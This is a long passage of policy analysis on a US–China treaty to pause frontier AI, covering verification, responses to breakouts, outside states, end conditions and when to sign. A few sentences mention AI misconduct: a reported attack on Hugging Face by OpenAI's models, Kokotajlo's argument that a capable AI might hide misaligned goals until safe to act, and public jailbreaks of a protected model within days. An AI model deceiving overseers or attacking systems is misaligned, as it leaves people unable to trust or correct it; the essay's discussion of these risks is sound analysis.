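In the last row, doubling the length of the explosion barely changes the date, because Gan keeps the follower six months behind and 12 months from catching up in both cases. A faster explosion could change those figures, so this result doesn't show that a treaty would be equally safe at any speed.

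### Adding safety research to the terms

A treaty could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulations, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Raising the follower's rate to match the leader's cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a 32 percent reduction.

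Gan applies the same reduction to the risk in his game, lowering it from 10 to 6.8 percent and raising the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. This small increase makes cheating less tempting and leaves more to spend on inspections. The shortest workable window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and the deal lasts until month 25.5. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety work adds no more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

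AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from work that makes AI more capable, because most research will probably advance both. As in Plan A, it would rely on publication to discourage companies from using the program to improve their models. But companies might then keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, making the experiments less useful.

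The overlap could also weaken the pause. AI Futures Project assumes in its modeling that spending 25 percent of compute on safety advances AI capability as much as spending 5 percent on capability directly. In Gan's example, a lab at full speed spends 50 percent on capability. By his square-root rule, the 25 percent safety program would advance capability at almost a third of full speed while both countries were supposed to be paused. Gan's model leaves out this effect, so his extra six and a half months are probably the best case.

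### How much the dates depend on the inputs

Gan chose the payoffs himself, and he acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Doubling the value of control, from 4 to 8, makes the deal end at about month 11 instead of month 18.9. The risk that governments attach to a lone breakout matters even more. If they put it at 15 percent instead of 20, the deal also ends at about month 11. If they put it at 25 percent, it lasts until about month 29. Experts disagree about this risk by well over five percentage points, and politicians disagree even more.

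More danger doesn't always help the deal hold, however. Gan also runs the game with the risks his own simulations produce, which are 2.3 percent for a pause that holds and 80 percent for a race. With those risks, the deal works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because the threat to restart such a dangerous race isn't credible at first. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, there is so little to gain from cooperation that the deal barely lasts beyond the first day. The exact month is therefore of very little use to negotiators. The direction of change is more reliable, since the window shrinks in every version where the follower's research capacity grows.

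The cost of monitoring is just as uncertain. At the start of the main example, inspections cost each country 0.86, more than half of what it gains from the deal. That looks far too high if the cost is only money, since Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and governments wouldn't have to buy it again at every review. But Gan counts only resources and leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman stress. If more intrusive inspections expose more secrets, the real cost could be higher than Gan's and rise as the window shrinks.

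In the model, every finding of cheating is also correct. Real inspectors would raise false alarms, and a government that restarted after every alarm would destroy a treaty its rival was keeping. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance its rival will cheat in a given year, and that inspectors have a 32 percent chance of raising an alarm if it does and an 11 percent chance if it doesn't. An alarm would then be right only about a quarter of the time. The government would want to check before acting, but a month of checking uses up as much of the window as a month of restarting, and would make the last workable date earlier, moving it from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

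Some of the simplifications make a deal look harder than it might be. The game covers a single round, but governments that expected to renew the deal many times would have more to lose by cheating. Others make a deal look easier. Gan assumes China always has 12 months to respond to an American breakout. If growing compute shortened that window as well, the deal could end at month 12.4.

### Plan A's five-year pause

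Compute growth is also a fixed input to the model. Compute doubles every six months whatever the two governments do, though a pause would probably change how much companies want to build. Under these assumptions, Plan A's pause from 2035 to 2040 would last more than three times as long as the deal in Gan's main example.

But Plan A projects much slower compute growth by then. Forethought quotes a supplement to the plan in which the world's compute doubles about every one to three years from 2034 to 2040 (about 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year). Refitting Gan's equations to slower growth, with the same initial six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, gives these approximate dates.

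| Compute doubles every | Last month at which the deal works |
|---|---|
| 6 months (Gan's example) | 19 |
| 12 months | 35 |
| 18 months | 51 |
| 36 months | 99 |

A 60-month pause would need to hold only until about month 53, because a cheater who started later could not catch up before the scheduled restart. At the fastest rate, the deal would fail in the third year. At the middle rate, it would fail shortly before month 53, and at the slowest, it would last years longer than needed.

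These dates are probably too generous to Plan A. Its pause could run past 2040, so negotiators couldn't count on a restart in month 60. China's share of the world's compute grows over the decade, so its supply would grow faster than the total. Plan A's openness would also bring the two countries closer in capability, leaving each less time to respond if the other broke out. The plan's limits don't guarantee the slow growth either. *Plan A by AI 2040* would cap growth in compute production at fourfold a year, which would double compute every six months, as in Gan's main example.

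### Freezing compute to stop the clock

The catch-up time shrinks only because the follower's research capacity grows. If the treaty froze that capacity on the first day, Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months for as long as the freeze held. That is longer than the original 12 months because the follower would gain no new chips while catching up. A freeze after one year would hold the catch-up time at about ten months, and a freeze after two years would hold it at about 6.6 months, which is already too short for a deal under Gan's payoffs.

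Inspectors could probably verify much of a freeze on hardware. A complete stop is simpler to check than a quota because any new AI chip would be a violation. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking suppliers' records for signs of secret construction, since data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. They suggest that inspectors compare buildings with their plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

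A limit on electricity would be a poor substitute. Scher and Thiergart report that new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as those from a year earlier. A country that kept replacing its chips could therefore double its compute about every 18 months without using more power. They also point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much as a few hundred megawatts. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, so reactors like these could power it.

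A freeze would keep the hidden supply of chips from growing, but it would not remove chips that were already missing when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten use their estimate of about a million untraced chips, around 5 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. In Gan's example, the follower's own research needs only the equivalent of 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, so a country that held even a third of the untraced chips might be able to run it in secret.

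Better methods are even harder to freeze than chips, and they have much the same effect as adding chips. At the threefold yearly improvement on which the MIRI draft bases its research ban, the follower's effective compute would double every seven or eight months without any new hardware. In the refitted equations, freezing chips while methods improve at that rate delays the end of the deal only from month 19 to about month 23. A freeze on chips would therefore do little without limits on research.

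Beijing may also refuse a freeze that leaves the United States with several times China's compute. The two governments could instead let China build up to an agreed level, but each new data center would shorten the time Washington had to respond. Slowing growth without freezing it would still help a great deal. If effective compute, which counts better methods as well as new chips, doubled every three years, the deal in Gan's example would last about eight years.

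## After a violation: responses, outsiders and the end of the agreement

Detecting a breakout doesn't by itself stop it. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. He considered four kinds of consequence: world opinion might turn against the cheater, or the injured country might react politically, take military steps to restore the position it would have had without the treaty, or take military steps that go further. In 1961 he asked, "After detection—what?" Almost four decades later, Roberts, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called this the fundamental question of arms control compliance.

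With AI, the response to a violation also has to come quickly. In Gan's main example, the response window is 12 months when a pause begins and shrinks to less than six months after two years.

### How quickly each answer works

Under the MIRI draft, an accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation was unconvincing, the executive council could order an inspection, and the accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. These steps would take about a week, plus however long the council deliberated. By Gan's figures, a week's delay would bring the end of a workable deal forward by about a month, which seems worth accepting to avoid a mistake.

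However, either country could veto an inspection of itself, because the council has to approve each inspection by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues would let both countries run their own intelligence efforts alongside the official inspections, and members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites. That might produce enough evidence to act on, but it wouldn't give inspectors access to a site if the country vetoed the inspection.

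Sanctions are slower. The United Nations imposed them on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but North Korea kept its weapons. A government that expected to take the lead within a year could wait them out. Washington also has fewer sanctions left to threaten, because it already restricts China's access to advanced chips with no treaty in force.

Restarting development is the answer that best fits a breakout measured in months. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, show why with a simple model. They give the deal a value of 1 to each country, and give both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. Keeping the deal is then better than cheating when

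value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheater's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the deal and a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only for a country with at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If its rival restarts at once, that chance stays close to half. But if winning is worth twice as much as the deal, the threshold falls to 56 percent, and a short head start might be enough. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, so cheating looks riskier in the model than it would to many leaders.

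A restart returns both countries to the race with their computing power intact and doesn't stop the cheater. Aarne and Petrie warn that the result could be extremely rapid and dangerous. If the chips enforced the rules, the injured country would also have to unlock its own before restarting, which would lengthen the cheater's head start.

The MIRI draft allows cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. A country that used force would have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory or try to change the target country's government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. Few generals would want to rely on that promise between two nuclear powers, where force carries the same risk of escalation as sabotage would without a treaty.

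| Answer | Speed | Effect on a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | 5 days under the MIRI draft | Clears up honest mistakes |
| Inspect the suspected site | 24 hours after approval | Confirms or weakens the suspicion |
| Impose sanctions | Often years | Raises the cost but may not stop the work |
| Restart development | At once in Gan's main example, or after one or two months | Limits the cheater's lead but revives the race |
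| Use force | Fast, if forces are ready | Might stop the work or start a war |

### When the evidence is unclear

Much of the evidence of a violation would be weaker than a photograph of a secret data center. A country might refuse an inspection, run a model that inspectors had not checked, or report that some of its chips were missing. Aarne and Petrie note that a government could lose chips on purpose and plausibly deny it. They suggest using chips that need a license to keep running. If a country could prove that nobody would renew the licenses of its missing chips, its rival would have less reason to worry about them, although chips built without this feature would remain a problem.

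The accuser may also be unable to publish its evidence. If the evidence came from a spy inside a covert project, the details could expose the spy, so other countries would have to take the accusation largely on trust.

Restarting after every alarm would be a poor solution. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance of a false alarm ending a deal that both countries are keeping. In Gan's main example, the deal is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so the deal's value falls to

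0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.2

Inspectors would then need a 45 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, up from 32 percent, because a country that might lose the deal anyway has less reason to keep it. Each government would also pay less for inspections. Together, these changes raise the shortest workable response window from about seven months to almost 14. That is longer than the window on the first day, so in this example frequent false alarms would prevent a deal altogether. With a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the deal would last until about month 8.

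A second check helps a great deal. Suppose an alarm has a one-in-four chance of being right, and a follow-up inspection detects four out of five real violations but wrongly reports a violation at one in ten innocent sites. If the inspection also reports a violation, the chance that the country is cheating rises to about 73 percent. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 7 percent. The inspection has to be independent of the first alarm, since a second look at the same faulty sensor would add nothing.

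Governments also need a way to keep the deal after a small violation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offender could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections. That might be enough if a company broke the rules without its government's knowledge. But if one government discovered that the other had a secret data center, it would reasonably wonder how many more there were.

### Whether the threat to restart is believable

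A government that catches its rival cheating still has to decide whether restarting is worth it. In Gan's game, it would restart if

chance of surviving a race × its share of control × value of control > extra development cost + added risk of catastrophe × value of survival

The left side is the strategic position the government would recover, and the right side is the cost and danger of racing to recover it. Money already spent on inspections makes no difference, because restarting wouldn't bring it back. In the main example, a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and a lone breakout carries 20 percent. The left side is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Because the left side is larger, the government would restart, and its rival knows that it would.

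With the other values unchanged, the threat stops being believable once leaders put the risk of a race causing a catastrophe above about 53 percent. In Gan's own simulations, a full-speed takeoff to superhuman research has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance is 80 percent when two countries are racing. At 80 percent, the left side falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 4, or 0.4. Restarting costs 0.6 in development alone, so a government that discovered a breakout would do better to stay paused. Its rival can work this out too, so even perfect inspections wouldn't deter cheating.

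Safety research gradually changes this. In Gan's simulations, a year of it at the normal pace cuts the danger at every later level of AI capability by almost two-thirds. After 6.1 months of pause, a race is safe enough for the threat to be believable, and a deal can begin to work. But the countries also gain less by avoiding a less dangerous race, so they will pay for less inspection. Meanwhile the response window keeps shrinking, and by month 10.4 adequate inspection costs more than they will pay.

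The deal also fails if the danger is low. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a race carries a 28 percent chance, and the threat to restart is believable from the first day. Each country then gains at most 1.44 from the deal, compared with about 2.9 in the more dangerous case. Gan finds that the deal lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if inspections cost half as much. The smaller gain can't be the only reason, because 1.44 is close to the 1.5 of the main example, where the deal lasts almost 19 months. Cheating is also more tempting when AI is safer, because a lone breakout is less dangerous.

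Leaders therefore have to think a race is dangerous enough to avoid, but safe enough to resume if the other side breaks the agreement. A president who won support for a treaty by telling voters that a race would probably kill them would have trouble threatening to start one.

Gan's game may make this problem look worse than it is, because its only choices are to keep waiting or return to a full race. A leader that was still ahead could restart slowly, using just enough compute to stay in front. That would be less dangerous than racing, and a more credible threat. China could not respond to an American breakout in the same way, because it would already be behind. It would have a greater need for a response other than racing, such as the power Plan A would give it to switch off American data centers.

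### Countries outside the deal

Even if both countries complied, a third could overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted, the next country would probably take a couple of years. They don't claim that this country would then have superintelligence, since nobody knows how far that is from the current frontier. But it would be advancing while the two most capable countries were paused, and either of them might then want to restart.

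The estimate is rough, and it depends on whether outsiders can get chips. By Epoch's count, countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022. Together they have more than China, but probably no single country has close to that much, and American companies own some of the chips. Washington and Beijing could slow an outsider considerably by controlling what it buys and rents.

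The MIRI plan for global enforcement is based on controlling access to AI chips. Members could buy chips from one another and use them under inspection, but they would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone else. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries unless the members stopped that too. Joining would therefore be the easiest way to get modern hardware. A country that refused to join and worked toward superintelligence could face sanctions and eventually force.

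Controls on hardware have a good chance of working while frontier AI needs thousands of chips. If better methods reduced that number enough to make the controls too weak, using force instead would be dangerous against an outsider with nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 190 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and all three are believed to have nuclear weapons. That treaty is still useful because a few more nuclear-armed states don't defeat its purpose, whereas a single outsider with superintelligence might make an AI treaty useless.

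Outsiders can also give a member a reason to leave. When the United States withdrew from its missile defense treaty with Russia in 2002, President George W. Bush said it needed to protect Americans from terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a similar case, in which a country outside an AI treaty acquires enough chips to match the treaty's leading members and starts building a data center. The fastest such data center so far took about four months to build, so Finke would let a member withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

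The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice before a member can withdraw. A long notice period gives the remaining members time to respond, but an outsider could overtake a government that is waiting to leave. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, so wider membership would allow a stricter treaty.

### How the limits could end

A treaty can end on a set date, when AI has become safe enough, or when the members have set up a joint project to develop AI. Finke compares these options on four criteria.

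| Condition for relaxing the limits | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term expires | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Safety work has made enough progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A joint global project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |

If the treaty has a fixed term, everyone can tell when it is over, but AI may still be unsafe on that date. Ending the treaty only when a safety condition is met would address the actual danger, if the governments can agree on a condition. They might ask a council of experts to judge whether AI is safe, or require a powerful model to pass a test.

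Tests can be misleading. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Companies would also have billions of dollars at stake, so they would try to meet the wording of any condition, even if they didn't meet its purpose. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could stage an accident.

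A joint project would remove much of the pressure to race, because the participants could decide together how fast to go. They would still have to decide when each step was safe. If the treaty could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could keep everyone else under the limits by not joining.

Finke recommends a combination, with a first stage of five years during which a new organization would work out the safety conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. This sensibly leaves the hardest scientific question until after signing, but the treaty would probably need a freeze on compute, or something equally effective, to survive the first five years.

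START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, had a 15-year term and could be extended five years at a time. Either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. New START, signed in 2010, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of violations, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

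The United States and Russia had known for five years when New START would end, but they had nothing to replace it. Russia offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

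### What a known end date does beforehand

One advantage of a fixed end date is that a follower that cheats near the end has too little time to overtake the leader before the scheduled restart. In Gan's 36-month pause, this applies to roughly the last four months.

But a country could benefit from cheating without overtaking its rival, by getting a head start on the race that follows the deal. Suppose a violation would end the deal, and each government values a head start as much as six more months of cooperation. Each would then gain by cheating once less than six months remained. If each expects the other to start cheating at that point, each has a reason to start slightly earlier. In theory, repeating this reasoning can give both governments a reason to cheat from the first day. A believable prospect of renewal would make this less likely.

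Much of the preparation would also be legal. Finke notes that developers who were confident the treaty would lapse could spend its last months getting ready to expand. They might build data centers, hire researchers and plan large training runs to start as soon as it ended. The treaty could forbid some of this, but inspectors would then have to judge whether a company was building a data center to serve its customers or to prepare for the treaty's end.

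A head start mattered less for nuclear weapons, because a few extra months of building missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries that already had thousands of warheads. In an intelligence explosion, a country could get halfway to superhuman research in a few months. Raising the limits in small steps, as Finke envisions, would reduce the problem, because a head start on one step would be worth less than a head start in an unrestricted race.

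The treaty also needs a rule for what happens if Washington and Beijing disagree about whether to continue. Under Finke's plan, either could end the treaty after five years by refusing to extend it, so both would have to prepare for that. The MIRI draft has no end date and requires the council's consensus to amend it, so either country could block a change to its main terms. Under that draft, a country could leave only by giving up its large AI chip clusters or making them unusable during the notice period. Neither superpower is likely to do that, and one that badly wanted to leave would probably stop complying instead.

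## Whether the deal must come before a decisive lead

A country that is sure of winning has little use for a treaty. That is the main reason to want Washington and Beijing to sign before either has a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the other side could no longer recover. The argument has four premises:

1. While neither government knows who will win, an agreement insures each of them against losing.
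2. Once one country has a decisive lead, it has little reason to make concessions, and the other cannot trust it to restrain itself.
3. A follower that sees such a lead coming has reason to attack or cheat before it arrives.
4. Inspections take a long time to set up, so the work has to start before anyone needs them.

### Why the stronger side's promise fails

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why two governments would fight when a settlement would spare both the damage of a war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Both sides may prefer some bargain to fighting, but they can't trust each other to keep it.

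Suppose the United States is about to pull far ahead in AI. It would like to promise not to exploit its advantage, and China would like to accept. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides in this position know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore act while it still can. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

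German leaders had this fear about Russia in 1914. Russia could have promised not to push too hard against Austria in the Balkans, but once it grew stronger it would have had good reason to break that promise. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself. He assumes that each side understands the other's aims perfectly, so better communication, such as the new incident channel, would not solve the problem.

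Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Let d be the fraction of the stakes that fighting would destroy. If both sides care a great deal about the future, the declining country prefers to fight when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than

d / (1 − d)

If a war would destroy 20 percent of what the two sides are competing for, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make starting it worthwhile. If it would destroy half or more, no fall is large enough. A nuclear war would surely destroy at least half, so on this account Beijing would have no reason to start one, however far behind it expected to be.

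Powell's condition also covers actions less destructive than nuclear war, including a coup or any other wasteful step that lets one side secure its share before power shifts. A secret AI project fits too, though it isn't one of his examples. If the project wasted only 5 percent of the stakes, a side that expected to lose just over five percentage points of its share would have reason to start it. The commitment problem therefore makes cheating more likely than deliberate nuclear war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of preemptive war is significant. That risk seems greatest if leaders believe they can keep an attack small.

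Repeated dealings often make cooperation easier, because a country that cheats can expect to be punished later. Fearon explains why this might fail by imagining two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Expecting to meet again doesn't protect either of them, because a dead man can't retaliate. Similarly, if a successful breakout brought permanent control, the hope of renewing a treaty wouldn't deter a country from attempting one.

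Signing early doesn't remove this problem, because a treaty signed in 2027 still has to hold in 2030, when one country may be much stronger. But an early treaty can prevent a decisive lead by limiting the chips and research that would produce one.

A rising country could also give away some of its new strength to avoid provoking an attack. Fearon finds a precedent in European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a similar pact, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When being ahead is very valuable, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

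Sharing can also go wrong because a concession may itself shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's that the two sides never fight if each concession changes the balance only slightly. Bargaining can break down when one concession changes it a lot, as giving up a mountain pass might. By this logic, sharing AI methods gradually would be safer than handing over a frontier model all at once.

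### Insurance and uncertainty

The idea that uncertainty encourages caution has some support from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, two countries race to build a dangerous technology, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. A country's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that it can use the technology without causing a disaster. Its performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level. Its chance of winning is

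1 / (1 + e^(−m × (its k − its rival's k)))

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A country whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and more than 99 percent if m is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is never riskier when neither country knows even its own capability than when each knows its own but not its rival's. A country that doesn't know its own capability has an even chance of being behind and can't tell whether cutting corners would help. This finding concerns safety choices, not treaties, but it fits the idea that governments are more cautious before they know who is ahead. Washington and Beijing already know that the United States leads by some months, but they don't know whether a lead that small would be decisive.

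When both countries know each other's capabilities, they sacrifice more safety to win the closer they are. Suppose that even the smallest advantage decides the race and that the loser gets only a tenth of what the winner gets. A leader that is ahead by 0.9 can choose complete safety. With a lead of 0.45, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, and with a lead of 0.09, it chooses 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. Openness is therefore safer than secrecy in many races but can be more dangerous in a very decisive race between bitter rivals. An intelligence explosion could make the race more decisive, because a small lead could grow quickly.

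Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar change in the history of the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the bomb began to look feasible, the physicists grew secretive and the American government hurried. This supports an early deal, because governments give up less by holding back before they see a clear path to winning.

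However, a leader may have its own reasons to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change the speed of their AI development at any time. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and the danger grows as the leading company gets further ahead of safety research. If the danger is high enough, the leader stops without any agreement and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is in between, either pattern can last. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

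Their equations also show how dangerous a race has to be before the companies would be better off slowing down together. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year in a full-speed race, and safety research advances half as fast as AI can. Both companies are then better off slowing to the pace of safety research if racing carries the equivalent of at least a 10 percent yearly risk of disaster. Faster safety research lowers that threshold, because the companies lose less by waiting for it.

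So a decisive lead need not end restraint, and it might even make a pause easier, as Amodei has argued. But a leader that pauses for its own safety hasn't conceded anything to its rival. It remains free to restart and to use its advantage, so the follower still has reason to be afraid. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile follower won't use a risky technology until it has caught up, but a capable and very hostile one may use it sooner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links falling behind to unsafe choices, though an experimental game is very different from a decision by Beijing.

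### Close rivals and uneven stakes

Gan's figures show a serious difficulty with signing when the two countries are as nearly equal as possible. In his main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up because it relies heavily on copying. A follower with as much compute as the leader doesn't need to copy, so it closes the same six-month gap in only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for.

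| Situation | Response window at the start | Last month at which the deal works |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12 months | 18.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace, not 13% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Equal compute, follower six months behind | 4.4 months | Never |
| Equal compute and capability, and a 9-month lead is decisive | 9 months | 5.7 |
| Equal compute and capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | 12.4 |
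| Leader expects 55% of control | 12 months | 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% of control | 12 months | 2.9 |

If inspections cost half as much, a deal with the follower with equal compute could begin, although by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

When two countries have equal capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. If even the smallest lead is decisive, no amount of inspection can deter a breakout. A deal becomes possible only if a lead has to reach about seven months to be decisive.

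A large lead also gives the follower less to gain from a deal. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over what follows, whether both pause or both race. If the leader instead expects 60 percent and the follower 40, the follower's payoff from a pause falls from 2.5 to 2.14, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. Inspectors then need a 43 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, up from 32 percent, and the follower will pay less for inspections because it gains less from the deal. Together, these changes end the deal at month 2.9.

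A lead therefore gives the leader more time to respond but the follower less reason to comply. Suppose China has a seventh of America's compute, as Epoch's count suggests, and can't copy American methods. With equal stakes, under Gan's formula, a deal can begin if China is at least three and a half months behind. If the United States expects 60 percent of control, China has to be more than seven months behind. The lag in public models is three months on a general index and six or seven months in hacking. The hacking lag would be enough in the first case, but neither lag would be enough in the second. If China could still copy, the required lag would be longer in both cases.

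These results favor signing while the United States has a modest lead that neither government expects to turn into control. They also suggest that the United States could gain by making a concession. Suppose it expects to get 60 percent of control in a race, but the treaty guarantees China half while both countries comply. Gan's equations then support a deal until about month 17 instead of month 2.9. The United States would still gain, since a pause would be worth 2.5 to it before monitoring costs and a race only 1.24.

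China would have to believe the guarantee, which brings back the commitment problem. A promise to share the benefits later would be weak. Chips that China already controlled, or American data centers that it could switch off, would be more convincing.

### The case for waiting

Governments may not accept limits until an accident frightens them. Even the MIRI draft's supporters acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. A visible failure that did limited damage, often called a warning shot, could create it.

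But there have already been warnings, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The US and China have since agreed to report incidents to each other, but not to limit AI development. A more serious accident might persuade them to do so, or it might do damage that no treaty could repair.

The most dangerous failures may also give no warning. In the interview Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo argues that a capable AI might realize it has the wrong goals and hide them until it no longer had to. Researchers can't simply test for such failures and fix them one at a time, so a government that waited for an obvious accident could act too late.

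Fear can also produce bad policy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warned in August 2026 that public pressure after an AI disruption could lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. A hurried treaty might be poorly reasoned too, and two governments that distrust each other would find it harder to correct than a domestic law.

A better reason to wait is that early limits may target the wrong thing. Scher and Thiergart use the amount of computation in a model's initial training as a stand-in for danger, but they expect that agreements may eventually have to cover later training or how people run finished models. Scher and colleagues set their own limits low partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Since either superpower could block an amendment, a badly chosen limit might stay in force.

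In another version of Gan's example, a deal can't work immediately because racing is at first so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to restart the race. That is a reason to do safety research first, but only a weak reason to delay negotiations, since they also take time.

Even if a treaty has to wait for an accident, preparing beforehand makes it much more likely to be in force in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a sufficiently alarming accident has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, and that a deal has to be in force within 18 months. If governments need a year after the accident to write terms and set up inspections, the accident has to happen in the first six months, which has a 17 percent chance. If they have prepared and need only three months, it can happen any time in the first 15 months, which has a 37 percent chance.

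### Inspection now, with a trigger for limits

Governments could build inspection tools before they agree on what to limit. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. IFP proposes hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a data center that outsiders could fully verify. It also wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal center that tests frontier models.

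Some of the work has to start especially early. Scher and Thiergart's examples include chips that can run models but not train them, and security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model. The United States could develop much of this alone, but it would need China's cooperation to count China's chips or build a data center that both countries trusted. The need to prepare is therefore a good argument for an early agreement on inspections, but it doesn't require both countries to accept a limit on AI that early.

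The limit could come later, through a trigger that both governments accept in advance. IFP suggests identifying the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research and setting thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, they would move people and chips to safety research, defenses against AI misuse, or putting existing AI to use. This may be easier to accept than an immediate pause, because people who doubt that AI can automate its own development should expect the limit never to take effect, and people who fear an intelligence explosion would have a plan for one.

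The MIRI draft also has a staged version that builds up to its full restrictions. Agreeing in advance to act when a trigger is met would commit governments to more than the current dialogue does.

Someone would still have to measure whether a country had reached the threshold. Anthropic itself produced the estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of its research, and a company approaching a limit would have reason to report a lower figure. Inspectors would need access to the models that labs use internally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay before rivals can see a new capability makes restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before anyone responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when monitoring is imperfect, companies that would stop if their rivals did can end up trying to outlast each other.

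Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about openness still matters, because in their model each country chooses its safety level only once and can't respond to what its rival does. If two close rivals compared their capabilities without agreeing on limits, each might decide to hurry, so the governments should agree on the consequences of crossing the threshold before they start comparing results.

They would also have to set the threshold early in the explosion. Gan's equations for his main example show how quickly the remaining time runs out. Suppose governments need two months to confirm that a lab has crossed the threshold and make it stop.

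| Threshold, as a share of the way from automated engineering to superhuman research | Time left at full speed | Progress when the lab stops |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 months | 35% |
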